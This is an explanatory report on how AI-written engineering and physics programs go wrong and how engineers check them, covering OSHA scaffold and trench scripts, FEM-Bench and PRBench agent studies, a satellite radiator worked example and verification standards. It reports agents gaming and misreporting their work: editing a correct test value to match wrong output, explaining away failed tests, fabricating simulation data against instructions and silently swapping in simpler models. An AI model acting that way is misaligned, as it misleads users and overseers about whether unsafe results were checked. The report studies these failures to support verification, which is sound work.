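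One request in the foreman's voice asked for a phone tool to work out whether some scaffold planks "are gonna break with two guys on them". It didn't give the men's weight or the planks' strength, so the model assumed that each man weighed 180 pounds and that the planks could hold 500. The script compared the men's combined weight of 360 pounds with 500 and printed "The scaffold planks are safe for two people." OSHA requires a scaffold to support its own weight plus at least four times its intended load. Under that rule, planks that can hold 500 pounds may carry at most 125 pounds, which is less than the assumed weight of one man.

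Anyone who knows the rule could spot the missing factor of four in the code within seconds. With the factor included, the script would have printed that the planks were unsafe, but that result would still have been based on a made-up value for their strength.

Another script gave the right answer using the wrong test. A worker asked whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. The model made up a rail strength of 500 newtons and a worker's mass of 70 kilograms. The script compared the rail's strength with the worker's weight, 687 newtons, and printed that the rail was not strong enough. The rail is too weak, because OSHA requires a guardrail to withstand at least 890 newtons, but the script never used that requirement. For a 50-kilogram worker, it would have printed that the same rail was strong enough.

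Citing the rule in the request didn't guarantee that the script would follow it either. One request, written in the safety manager's voice, cited the exact clause on protecting people in trenches from cave-ins. That clause requires protection in any trench 5 feet deep or more, unless it is entirely in stable rock. The script used a limit that appears nowhere in the clause. Under that limit, the soil in the script's example needed protection only in trenches deeper than 10 feet, so the script printed that a 10-foot trench needed none.

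The 45 percent figure is rough. The judge did not have the text of the regulations and relied on what it had learned about them in training. Two software developers graded 90 of the scripts by the same criteria and agreed closely with the judge (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Neither developer was a safety specialist, though, so they and the judge could have made the same mistakes about what a rule requires. The three cases above are more reliable because Uddin, an authorised OSHA trainer, reviewed them against the regulations.

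The test conditions also made some faults more likely. Uddin told the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing, because the test could not run scripts that paused for input. As a result, 65 percent of the scripts for the safety manager and 87 percent of those for the worker relied on invented site data. In an ordinary chat, a model might have asked how strong the planks were. But the instruction doesn't explain the missing factor of four or the wrong trench depth. All three models were small, and two date from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

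### Finite element programs by stronger models

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave much stronger models much harder programs to write. Their tasks extend FEM-Bench, a benchmark in finite element analysis, the standard way to calculate how complex solid parts bend, stretch or vibrate. The analysis divides a part into small pieces called elements, which meet at points called nodes. Within each element, a simple formula approximates how the material moves. The program combines the elements into one large system of equations and solves it for the movement of every node. Engineers usually use an established software package for this, but the models had to write parts of such a package.

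The 17 tasks include the bending of thin plates, metal that stays deformed after the load comes off, and a solid block that vibrates under a sudden load. Each task describes the physical problem, the numerical method and the exact form of the inputs and outputs, so the model implements a method but seldom has to choose one. Hamdi and colleagues ran every program on a fixed set of inputs and compared the results with those of a correct version.

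Fifteen models attempted each task five times, writing the program in a single reply without being able to run it. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1 percent of its programs correct. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 82.4 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last with 32.9 percent. Results varied even more between tasks than between models. Fourteen of the 15 models succeeded on every attempt at one task, dividing a disc into triangles. On another task, about the formulas inside one type of triangular plate element, 4 of the 75 programs were correct.

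Six of the models also worked as agents that could run their code and revise it. One of the two agent systems, SimpleAgent, accepted a program only if the agent's most recent run had finished without an error. Agents submitted 501 programs under this rule, and 146 of them (29 percent) were wrong.

### One success in three tries, or three

Asking a model for the same program several times can produce both correct and incorrect versions. Hamdi and colleagues therefore report both the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct and the chance that all three are.

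In their example, a model succeeds in three of its five attempts at a task. There are ten ways to pick three attempts from the five. Only two attempts failed, so every group of three contains at least one success, and the first figure is 100 percent. Only one of the ten groups consists entirely of successes, so the second figure is 10 percent.

Over all 17 tasks, Claude Opus 5 working in SimpleAgent averaged 96.5 percent for at least one success and 77.1 percent for three. The higher figure is useful to someone who can recognise a correct program, such as an engineer who can discard versions that don't match a trusted result. Someone who asks once and reports the answer depends on the single-attempt success rate, which was 85.9 percent.

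Four of the 17 tasks account for the whole gap. Opus 5 solved the other 13 on all five attempts, but only 8 of its 20 attempts at these four were correct. Its failures were therefore concentrated in a few kinds of problem rather than scattered at random.

Letting a model run its code can make it more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts without making it more likely to succeed all three times. In SimpleAgent, GPT-5.6 Luna's chance of at least one success rose from 70.6 to 80.6 percent, while its chance of three successes stayed at about 38 percent.

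### How agents' own checks fail

Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong submissions from the two agent systems, SimpleAgent and OpenHands, and found that the agent had always checked its program in some way before submitting it. They sorted the faults in these checks into six types, and a single submission could have several.

In 73.1 percent of the submissions, the tests covered too few situations. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for a vibrating solid and tested it only on a cube with sides of length 1, aligned with the coordinate axes. The program passed and then failed on a mesh of distorted elements. Such a cube can hide mistakes because its side length, face area and volume all equal 1. Similarly, a beam program tested only on a span of 1 would pass even if it used L³ where it should use L⁴.

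Checks that were too general appeared in 70.3 percent of the submissions. On the same task, GLM-5.2 took a few general properties as confirmation that its program was correct. These included the symmetry of the stiffness matrix, the table of numbers that relates the forces on the nodes to their movements, and the solid's lack of resistance when all of it moves together. Every correct program for this task has these properties, but so do many wrong ones. A mistake that doubled every number in the matrix would preserve both properties but halve the calculated movement under a steady load. Just over half of the submissions had both overly general checks and poor coverage.

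In 28.5 percent of cases, the tests contained the same error as the program. In a task about metal that hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the misreading both in the program and to work out the answers the tests should expect. The program's results matched those answers, but it failed four of the benchmark's five checks. More tests based on the same misreading would not have helped.

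In 12.0 percent of cases, the agent explained away a failed test or changed the test to fit the program. Kimi K3 worked out a correct expected stress, then replaced it with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output. In another 6.0 percent, the agent altered the program after testing it. GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula for permanent strain late in its work and submitted it unchecked. The accumulated strain came out negative, which is impossible. The remaining fault, in 4.4 percent of cases, was a test too lenient for the program to fail. Luna once allowed an error larger than the movement it was testing for, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

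Most of these agents could have truthfully reported that all their tests passed. A user would have had to read the tests to learn how little that meant.

Three AI models classified each submission, and GPT-6 Astra decided the 145 cases in which they disagreed. The sample contains only wrong submissions. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested them just as poorly, so the percentages don't show how much each fault adds to the risk of an error.

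### A tester that cannot read the code

The models that write the best programs do not always write the best tests. In a separate task, Hamdi and colleagues asked all 15 models to write tests, and counted a test as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones they had prepared.

| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
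| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, but only half of its tests worked. Luna ranked higher for its tests than for its programs. The two columns measure different things, so a model's scores in them are not directly comparable, but the rankings clearly differ.

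Hamdi and colleagues responded to the failures of self-checking by dividing the work between two agents, in an experiment they call exploratory. A coder writes the program, and a tester writes its own tests from the same task description. The tester can run the compiled program but can't see the source code or the coder's conversation, so it can't simply copy the coder's reasoning into its tests. It keeps its tests from one version of the program to the next and sends the coder written comments. Only the tester can approve the final submission.

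With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was 97.6 percent and the chance of three successes was 88.8 percent, both the highest in the study. With the roles reversed, the figures were 91.8 and 84.7 percent.

A separate tester can catch errors that the coder misses. In one run, Fable 5.1 wrote a program to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms, and Astra tested it. The first version matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about eleven decimal places, but when Astra tried other loads and meshes, 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, but 4 tests still failed. Astra then moved the whole boundary sideways by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but the middle node ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in the element formulas. Its third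 version passed the benchmark's own checks and all 27 tests that Astra had written by then.

It's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the roles. Hamdi and colleagues did not test Fable 5.1 or Astra as single agents, so the only comparison is with programs that these models wrote without running them. For those programs, the chance of three successes was 68.8 percent for Astra and 79.4 percent for Fable. Some of the gain may come from running and revising the code, or from using more computing time. The coder and tester also work from the same description, so they can misunderstand it in the same way. In 16 of the 170 runs, the tester approved a program that was wrong.

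### When an agent swaps in a simpler model

FEM-Bench specifies which method the agent should use. Research papers usually omit some details, as do many engineering requests. *PRBench* (2026), from the School of Physics at Peking University, measures how well agents reproduce published results when they have to fill in such details. Its 30 tasks cover 11 branches of physics. The agent receives a paper and instructions, writes the simulation from scratch and produces the numbers behind the paper's figures. Physicists had already reproduced each paper, so the graders had correct data to compare with.

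The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34 percent, and none of the agents fully reproduced a paper. The score includes credit for understanding the method as well as for correct code and data, and the agents did much better at understanding the method than at the other two.

Some of the agents quietly replaced the paper's model with a simpler one. In the full model for one task, on the structure of atomic nuclei, each proton and neutron moves in a field that depends on all the others, so the program has to recalculate the field and the particles in turn until the two agree. The agent kept the field fixed and solved a much simpler equation for one particle at a time. Its values for the size of the nucleus and the energy that holds it together were reasonably good, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, while the benchmark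 allowed an error of 0.5 million.

Someone who compared only the sizes and total energies with the paper would have concluded that the simulation worked. The arched strip described earlier had the same problem. The force was accurate, but the bending moment was badly wrong.

An agent could make a similar substitution in a structural analysis. When a tall frame sways, the weight it carries pushes it further over. An ordinary linear analysis leaves out this push, so it understates the sway by a fraction roughly equal to the load divided by the load at which the frame would buckle. At a twentieth of the buckling load, the error is about 5 percent, but at half the buckling load, the real sway is twice the calculated one. If an analysis that includes the push fails to converge, an agent can switch to the linear version and get clean results. To notice the switch, a reader would need to look at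 the code or know roughly how close the frame is to buckling.

In other *PRBench* substitutions, the agent defaulted to familiar conventions. In one task, it replaced an older paper's formulation of the equations with the version common in current software. The paper used k for the strength of the force that binds quarks together, while the modern version uses the similar-looking κ for something else, and the agent confused the two. An engineer who asks for a calculation to an old design standard faces a similar risk if a symbol's meaning has since changed.

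The agents also made small mistakes in programs whose overall method was right. A task on very short laser pulses required the program to reorder its data before a Fourier transform, which converts a spectrum into a signal over time. The agent left out the reordering, which shifted the pulse from time zero to 500 femtoseconds earlier. The output covered only the period around time zero, so it showed almost no light, but the program raised no error. In another case, Codex wrote scripts that ran to the end but produced no data. The agents seldom traced strange results like these to their cause or tested their programs on a simple case with a known answer.

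Several agents invented data. They typically began with a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow progress, and then filled the output files using a simple formula or numbers typed directly into the code, which the instructions forbade. One task used a method that sweeps back and forth along a chain of quantum particles, improving the solution on each pass. The agent's "sweeps" only repeated the preparatory stage. Its plotting scripts drew decay curves using constants the agent had chosen in advance, without using the simulation. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

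Unlike a chat reply about a program that never ran, this case involves a program that did run, and rerunning it would produce the same curves. A reviewer would have to trace the plotted numbers back through the code to find that they did not come from the simulation.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The agents in *PRBench* ran on models from early 2026 or earlier, and there seem to be no published scores for later models. Results on newer benchmarks are mixed.

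In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), agents write physics simulations that have to be correct and run fast on graphics processors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got all 50 tasks right with one attempt at each. Three of the other four models scored between 86 and 88 percent, and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 52 percent. These results show that a strong model can write simulations that give correct results.

Reproducing papers is still much harder. UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026) has 93 such tasks, many of them in engineering fields such as antennas and optical devices, and the agents work with professional simulation software. The evaluators delete the output of the agent's program, run the program again from scratch and grade only the new output, partly with an AI model. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59 percent, but no agent fully reproduced more than 13 of the 93 papers (a score above 90 percent).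 For 71 papers, no agent managed a full reproduction. The agents often made good progress in building and running the simulations but then failed to show that the results supported the paper's claim.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) left agents even more to decide for themselves. It is a set of 56 tasks that physicists based on their own research. The agent gets a goal and has to plan the work, produce the numbers and write the paper. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed in 27.4 percent of its attempts. Passing requires a sound paper as well as correct numbers, so a failure doesn't always mean that the numbers were wrong. The researchers read 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and found that its main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition. Gaps in its knowledge of physics and errors in running the code mattered less.

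The benchmarks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but how much the agent has to decide probably explains part of the difference in results. A request that specifies the equations, supports, loads and output resembles a FEM-Bench task. If an engineer asks only whether a bracket is strong enough, the agent has to choose the loads, how the bolts hold the bracket and what counts as failure, and the program will usually run even if those choices are wrong.

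## Which checks catch the errors that remain?

Engineers have many ways to check a calculation that runs without an error message. Some checks take a minute and need only the answer, while others need the program, a second engineer or a laboratory. Different checks catch different errors, and one small problem is enough to compare them.

A computer chip on a satellite produces 700 watts of heat. Space has no air to carry the heat away, so it has to leave as infrared radiation from a panel called a radiator. How large must the panel be if it runs at 60 °C, radiates from one face and points at deep space? The heat that a surface radiates is

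Q = εσAT⁴,

where Q is the heat in watts, A the area, T the temperature in kelvin (60 °C is 333.15 K) and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/(m²·K⁴). The emissivity ε compares the surface with a perfect radiator, for which it equals 1. A white coating might have an emissivity of 0.9. Deep space is so cold that it sends almost nothing back. The area is therefore

A = 700/(0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333.15⁴) = 1.11 m².

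### Checks that take minutes

The easiest check is a rough estimate. A perfect radiator near room temperature (300 K) gives off about 460 watts per square metre. The panel is 11 percent hotter in kelvin, and 1.11⁴ is about 1.5, so it can give off at most about 700 watts per square metre. The area must therefore be slightly more than 1 m². Putting 60 (°C) into the formula instead of 333.15 (K) gives about 1,060 m², about a thousand times the estimate. The estimate also rules out 0.56 m², the result of counting both faces, because even a perfect radiator would need 1.00 m². But it is too rough to distinguish 1.11 m² from 1.00 m², the result of leaving out the emissivity.

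Checking dimensions doesn't catch the Celsius mistake, since Celsius and kelvin both measure temperature, but unit-aware code can. By default, Pint, the library in the earlier beam program, stops with an error if a program tries to raise a temperature in degrees Celsius to the fourth power. This works only if the temperature has the right unit label, so a user who types "60 kelvin" by mistake still gets 1,060 m². As with the beam, checking units exposes a wrong power, such as T³ instead of T⁴, but not a missing unitless factor, such as the emissivity.

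Another quick check is to change an input by a known factor, or push it to an extreme, and see whether the answer changes as it should. Doubling the absolute temperature, which means going from 60 °C to 393 °C, must divide the area by 16, because 2⁴ = 16. A program with the Celsius mistake divides the area by about 1,840 and fails. If the tester instead changes 60 to 120, the faulty program divides the area by 16 and passes, while a correct program that converts its input to kelvin divides it by only 1.9 and fails.

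Conservation laws provide another check. In steady operation, the heat entering the panel must equal the heat leaving it, and the 1.11 m² panel passes with 700 watts in and 700 watts out. A similar check on airflow would have exposed the error in the storm calculation described earlier, in which only half the air flowing in at the side came out at the top.

However, a balance covers only the flows that somebody thought to list. Near the Earth, sunlight brings 1,361 watts to each square metre of a surface that faces the Sun. If the panel absorbs a tenth of that, the area becomes

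A = Q/(εσT⁴ − αS) = 700/(628.7 − 136.1) = 1.42 m²,

where S is the sunlight and α the fraction absorbed. A 1.11 m² panel in the same sunlight would heat up until it could radiate the extra energy as well, at about 77 °C.

Comparing a program with the deep-space equation can't reveal this omission, because the equation leaves out sunlight too. The program even passes the doubling test because of the omission. With sunlight included, doubling the temperature divides the area by about 20, so an engineer who knows that the panel will face the Sun should be suspicious of a factor of exactly 16. Running the program at −46 °C is more informative. At that temperature, a panel in sunlight absorbs as much as it radiates, so it can't get rid of any heat from the chip, however large it is. If the program returns an ordinary area, it has left out the Sun.

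Long derivations need a check on the algebra between steps, which software can do by putting numbers into both sides of each equation. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, ran this check while language models were still writing. If the values differed, the software interrupted the model, showed it both values and let it redo the step. On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.0 percent for the best of three openly available models, and by 3.0 and 1.4 points for the others. Each check took about 25 milliseconds of processor time.

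The check covers only the equations. Elimelech and colleagues point out that it can miss a misread problem, a wrong strategy or a mistaken premise behind a valid calculation. It would have passed the algebra in ChatGPT's cantilever beam derivation, which was correct but started from the wrong bending moments, and it would also pass the correct arithmetic in 60⁴ = 12,960,000.

### Problems with known answers

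If the program is available, the obvious test is to run it on a reference case, a problem whose answer is already known. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) recommends taking that answer from an exact formula or a very accurate numerical solution. For the radiator, a hand calculation is enough. A surface at 300 K with an emissivity of 0.8 gives off 367 watts per square metre, so it needs 2.72 m² to get rid of 1,000 watts. A program that leaves out the emissivity returns 2.18 m² and fails. The test catches this error only if the emissivity isn't 1, because leaving out a factor of 1 doesn't change the answer.

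A published number is a poor reference case if its assumptions are missing. Slashdot's *The Space-Based Data Center Hype Machine Is Already In Orbit* repeats a figure from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which put the radiator for a 700-watt Nvidia H100 chip at about 1.4 m². The summary gives no temperature or emissivity and does not mention sunlight on the panel. The sunlit calculation above also comes to 1.4 m², but the match does not confirm it, because several other calculations give the same area.

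| Assumptions | Area |
|---|---|
| Sunlight, a tenth absorbed; emissivity 0.9; 60 °C | 1.42 m² |
| Deep space; emissivity 0.72; 60 °C | 1.39 m² |
| Deep space; emissivity 0.9; 41 °C | 1.41 m² |
| Deep space; emissivity 0.9; panel cools from 60 °C at one end to 20 °C at the other | 1.41 m² |

An analyst who got any of these results could report that it matched Spectrum's figure. But at most one of the calculations can be the one behind that figure, and they lead to different designs. A darker coating would make the panel too small only in the first.

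Slashdot also repeats Spectrum's estimate of 2,500 radiators, each 80 m², for a 100-megawatt data centre. That is 500 watts per square metre, the same as the figure for one chip implies. The two figures agree because both are based on the same assumption, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

The last row of the table needs more than one line of arithmetic, because each part of the panel radiates a different amount. A program would typically cut the panel into strips, average the radiation at the two edges of each strip and add up the results. This method is second-order, so halving the strip width should cut the error about fourfold. The temperature in this example falls steadily along the panel, so calculus gives the exact answer, 494.76 watts per square metre. The table compares a correct program with one that mistakenly uses only the hotter edge of each strip.

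| Strips | Correct program (W/m²) | Error | Faulty program (W/m²) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502.77 | 8.01 | 628.66 | 133.90 |
| 2 | 496.76 | 2.00 | 559.71 | 64.95 |
| 4 | 495.26 | 0.50 | 526.73 | 31.97 |
| 8 | 494.88 | 0.13 | 510.62 | 15.86 |

Both programs approach the right answer, but the faulty one's error only halves each time, which is the sign of a coding mistake. If an engineer stops at eight strips with the faulty program, the panel comes out 3 percent too small.

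Most real problems have no exact answer to compare with, but an analyst can compare the changes in the result from one run to the next. The correct program's results change by 6.01, then 1.50, then 0.38, each about a quarter of the previous change. For a second-order method, the remaining error is about a third of the last change, or 0.13 here.

Refinement reduces the error in solving an equation but does not correct a wrong equation. If the code uses Celsius instead of kelvin, each refinement step still cuts that error about fourfold, but the solution converges to a wrong value.

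If an equation has no convenient exact solution, the tester can invent one. This is the method of manufactured solutions. Suppose the program also lets heat flow through the metal along the panel. In steady operation,

kb T″ + s = εσT⁴,

where k is how well the metal conducts heat, b its thickness, T″ the curvature of the temperature profile and s the heat supplied to each square metre. The tester picks a profile, such as T = 333.15 − 40(x/L)², where x is the distance along a panel of length L. Its curvature is −80/L², so the equation holds if

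s = εσT⁴ + 80kb/L².

For an aluminium panel 1 metre long and 2 mm thick, with k = 200 W/(m·K), the last term is 32 watts per square metre. The tester gives the program this supply of heat, sets the end temperatures to match the chosen profile and checks that the program returns that profile. The test checks only the mathematics, so it doesn't matter that no chip heats a panel in this pattern. If the program has left out the thickness b, it will return the wrong profile.

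A straight-line profile from 60 to 20 °C has no curvature, so the conduction term vanishes and a program with that term wrong would still pass. The quadratic profile tests that term, but many second-order programs reproduce a quadratic exactly at any strip width, so the tester needs a profile such as a cosine to test the rate of convergence too. No manufactured solution would reveal the missing sunlight, because the tester builds the solution from the program's own equation.

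### Uncertain inputs and weak tests

A program can solve its equation correctly and still give a poor answer if the inputs are uncertain. Sensitivity analysis finds which inputs matter by changing them, one at a time in its simplest form.

| Change | Area in deep space | Area in sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 m² | 1.42 m² |
| Chip produces 770 W instead of 700 W | 1.22 m² | 1.56 m² |
| Panel runs at 50 °C instead of 60 °C | 1.26 m² | 1.67 m² |
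| Emissivity is 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 1.25 m² | 1.66 m² |
| Coating absorbs a fifth of the sunlight instead of a tenth | 1.11 m² | 1.96 m² |

White coatings tend to darken in orbit, so the change in the last row is realistic. It has the largest effect in the table for the sunlit calculation, so an engineer would look for measurements of old coatings first. The deep-space equation leaves this input out, so changing it has no effect on the result and sensitivity analysis can't rank it.

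Changing the emissivity and rerunning the program catches one common coding mistake. If the calculated area stays the same, the program is probably ignoring the user's value and using a number typed in elsewhere in the code.

Tests can be faulty too, as the agents' self-checks on finite element programs showed. Programmers can look for faulty tests by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether the tests fail, which is called mutation testing. The table applies four of the checks to five versions of the radiator program, each with a different fault. The estimate check accepts any area from 1 to 10 m², and the reference case is the one with an emissivity of 0.8.

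| Fault | Area | Estimate | Units | Doubling T | Reference case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius for kelvin | 1,058 m² | caught | caught if labelled °C | caught | caught |
| T³ for T⁴ | 371 m² | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Both faces counted | 0.56 m² | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| Emissivity left out | 1.00 m² | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Sunlight left out | 1.11 m² | missed | missed | missed | missed |

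A tester with only the first three checks would find that the program without emissivity passes them all, and would know to add a reference case. The exercise works only for faults the tester can think of. A reference case in sunlight would catch the last fault, but someone who forgot the Sun when writing the program will probably forget it in the tests too.

### A second calculation and a measurement

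In an independent check, another person redoes the calculation without seeing the first engineer's method or code, and may catch something the first engineer forgot. The checker needs the original problem, not the first engineer's version of it. A checker who is given the formula and an emissivity of 0.9 will get 1.11 m² again and appear to confirm it. One who is told only that a satellite in Earth orbit has to get rid of 700 watts may well include heat from the Sun and get 1.42 m². The two would then compare assumptions because their answers differ by 28 percent.

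A second language model can also do the calculation, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Different models returned the same wrong value for the problem about gravity on a rotating Earth, and the separate testers sometimes approved finite element programs that were wrong. Agreement between two people isn't proof either, because one could assume sunlight and the other a duller coating, and both would report 1.4 m². They should compare their assumptions even when their answers match.

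Only a measurement can reveal an effect that nobody thought of. Besides direct sunlight, a panel in Earth orbit receives infrared radiation from the planet and sunlight reflected off the clouds. The panel is also cooler than the chip, since heat has to flow from the chip to the panel. Each of these effects increases the area needed. The company Starcloud has flown one H100 in orbit, and according to a Spectrum editor quoted by Slashdot, the radiator was too weak for the chip to run at full power. This is a warning about such calculations, but we would need the radiator's size and temperature to tell which assumption was wrong.

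A measurement made under the wrong conditions can also mislead. In a dark vacuum chamber with cold walls, the 1.11 m² panel would hold 60 °C as predicted. For this reason, Oberkampf and Trucano want experiments designed specifically to test a model, with the conditions recorded in detail. They also want error estimates for both the calculation and the measurement, and consider plotting the two on the same graph inadequate on its own. Suppose the panel radiates 680 watts in the chamber instead of 700. If the emissivity is uncertain by 0.05, the prediction is uncertain by about 39 watts, so the engineer can learn very little from the 20-watt shortfall.

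### Faults in trusted software

Engineers used these checks long before language models existed, and they still need them for established software. The Structural Engineer's *CROSS Safety Report* (2026) describes a steel section with wrong data in a structural analysis program's database. Somebody noticed the error and reported it to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a confidential scheme for safety concerns. The report advises engineers to use varied methods of quality assurance with such software.

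The steel beam from the start of this subject shows why the checks need to be varied. Its section has I = 8,356 cm⁴ and it sags 9.6 mm. If a database listed I as 8,856 by mistake, the program would return 9.1 mm, a believable sag in the right units. The sag would still grow sixteenfold when the span doubled, the forces would balance, and refining the mesh would bring the answer closer to 9.1 mm. A second engineer with the same software would get 9.1 mm too. To find the error, somebody has to compare the value of I with the steelmaker's tables or repeat the calculation with data from another source.

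Even a check against a second source can repeat the original error. In a post on the software company Autodesk's forum, *Incorrect cross-sectional area of HSS columns in Robot CSA S16 implementation*, a user reported that the program Robot overstated the area of hollow steel columns, and so their strength, by about 10 percent. For a square tube 254 mm wide with a 16 mm wall, the Canadian steel code lists 13,200 mm². Calculating the area from those dimensions, with typical rounded corners, gives about 14,500 mm², which is also about 10 percent too high, probably because the code allows for walls thinner than their nominal size. This calculation would have seemed to confirm Robot's result, and only the code's table showed the difference.

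Other reports to CROSS concern how engineers use software. IStructE's *What we’re learning from CROSS* discusses one of several similar submissions, in which problems with the software model left a flat concrete slab under-designed. The Structural Engineer's *CROSS Safety Report* (2025) covers outdated software that may be giving unsafe results. In Building Engineer's *CROSS UK*, the scheme advises designers of steel connections to verify both the model and the software, validate the results and beware of relying too much on the computer.

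Voluntary reports like these can't show how often commercial software is wrong. But a popular package has many users, any of whom may notice a fault, and the supplier can then correct it for everyone.

### The order in which standards place the checks

Oberkampf and Trucano treat verification as mainly a mathematical problem and validation as mainly a physical one. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics makes the same division in its *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998).

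Verification should come before the comparison with measurements, because a coding mistake and a wrong input can cancel each other out. Suppose a radiator program leaves out the emissivity, and its user believes that the panel absorbs 15 percent of the sunlight when it absorbs 10. In sunlight, the program predicts a net loss of 494 watts per square metre and the true value is 493, so a test would seem to validate the program. In the Earth's shadow, the program predicts 699 watts per square metre, but the true value is 629. Checking the program against a single reference case would have exposed the mistake before anyone built a test panel.

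NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B (NASA, 2024), sets out a fuller sequence. Before anyone writes code, engineers check that the design of the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. At this stage an engineer would ask what else heats the panel, and could find the missing sunlight with almost no effort. Code verification then establishes that the program contains everything in the design and nothing more. Solution verification checks for numerical errors and typing mistakes, and engineers repeat it every time they use the program. NASA suggests, for example, having the program copy all its inputs to a log, where a temperature of 60 kelvin would stand out. The last step is the comparison with measurements, although in practice the steps often overlap.

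The standard covers all kinds of models, so it leaves detailed methods to guides for particular fields. These include AIAA's guide for fluid flow and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for solid mechanics, V&V 10. NASA also adapts some of its definitions from V&V 10.

NASA requires a record of the range of inputs over which tests have shown the program to be correct, and of the range over which it has matched the real system. Anyone who uses the program outside either range must attach a warning to the results and state which limit was exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect. If a radiator program had been tested only for panels in the dark, a result for a sunlit panel would need such a warning.

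The standard also grades the evidence from 0 to 4, separately for verification, validation and several other factors. A vibe-coded analysis starts at level 0, which means insufficient evidence, on both verification and validation. Validation reaches level 2 when the key results match data from a sufficiently similar system, such as another satellite's radiator. Level 3 requires data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires all the results to match over the system's full range of real operation. NASA advises against combining the grades, so thorough testing of the code can't make up for a missing comparison with reality. If the analyst used a commercial package, the grades have to take account of the package, which NASA notes people sometimes neglect, as well as the model built with it.

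It is less clear how the standard applies to a language model. In the accompanying handbook, NASA (2026) explains that the standard should apply to most AI models that predict how a real system will behave, but may be less applicable to chatbots that only support the work. The standard is easy to apply to a program written by a chatbot, because the program makes the prediction and engineers can test it like any other. It is hard to apply to a calculation made in conversation, where the chatbot itself predicts the area of the panel, because the user typically can't examine the model or the data behind it and has no program to verify.

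### How much checking is enough?

The full sequence would be excessive for most calculations. NASA decides how critical a model is by combining the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence on that decision. Consequences range from negligible to catastrophic, which includes death, permanent disability and the total loss of hardware. Influence is lowest when there are ample data from the real system and highest when the model is the only source of information. The people responsible for each project, rather than NASA's standard, set the minimum grade of evidence, and they report any shortfall.

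The radiator calculation could need almost any level of checking, depending on its use. In a blog post about whether data centres in space make sense, an error of 30 percent in the area would probably not change the argument, but an error by a factor of a thousand would. The estimate, the units check, the doubling test and a moment's thought about what else heats the panel take a few minutes and are enough to rule out the larger error. An engineer who uses the figure to compare two satellite designs needs the program, a few reference cases, a sensitivity analysis and preferably a second calculation. If the panel is going to fly and the chip will fail when it overheats, the design also needs a test in a vacuum chamber with simulated sunlight.

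Measurements are often hardest to get where an error would do the most harm. Oberkampf and Trucano give examples of events that nobody can test at full scale, such as the catastrophic failure of a nuclear plant's containment building or a fire spreading through a high-rise. They recommend validating the model in stages, on simpler parts of the system that engineers can test. Without full-scale measurements, engineers rely more on the other checks.

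They also observe that a misleading simulation in a conference paper has little impact by comparison. That holds only while nobody uses the number outside the paper. If a designer orders a 1.11 m² panel based on a blog post, the same calculation has different consequences, and the few minutes of checking that were enough for the post are no longer enough.

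## How well do human and AI reviewers find the errors?

Having a colleague or a second language model read the work for mistakes is simpler than testing the program, but both miss many errors. In experiments, people working alone find about 60 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet. The best AI reviewers of 2026 find roughly 60 to 80 percent of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers, but planted errors are often easier to find than a method that was wrong from the start.

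### Students judging a model's answers

*Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) tested whether engineering students notice when a model's solution is wrong. Thirty-eight students at one university saw four multiple-choice questions, each with the answer GPT-5.1 had chosen and a brief explanation. Two of the answers were wrong. The students judged each answer without using AI and rated their confidence.

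| Question | GPT-5.1's answer | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | wrong | 36 of 38 (94.7%) |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | wrong | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Mechanics 2 | right | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | right | 26 of 38 (68.4%) |

In Deutsch and Oca's study, students accepted wrong answers 8 percent of the time and rejected right answers 21 percent of the time, mostly with high confidence in both cases. Deutsch and Oca conclude that students don't reliably detect wrong solutions, but by these figures the students detected them fairly well and had more trouble recognising correct ones.

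False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 problems right, and a reviewer judges its answers as accurately as the students did on average. The reviewer would catch 4.6 of the 5 wrong answers but also reject 20 right ones. More than four in five of the rejected answers would be correct, and the reviewer would need some other check to identify them.

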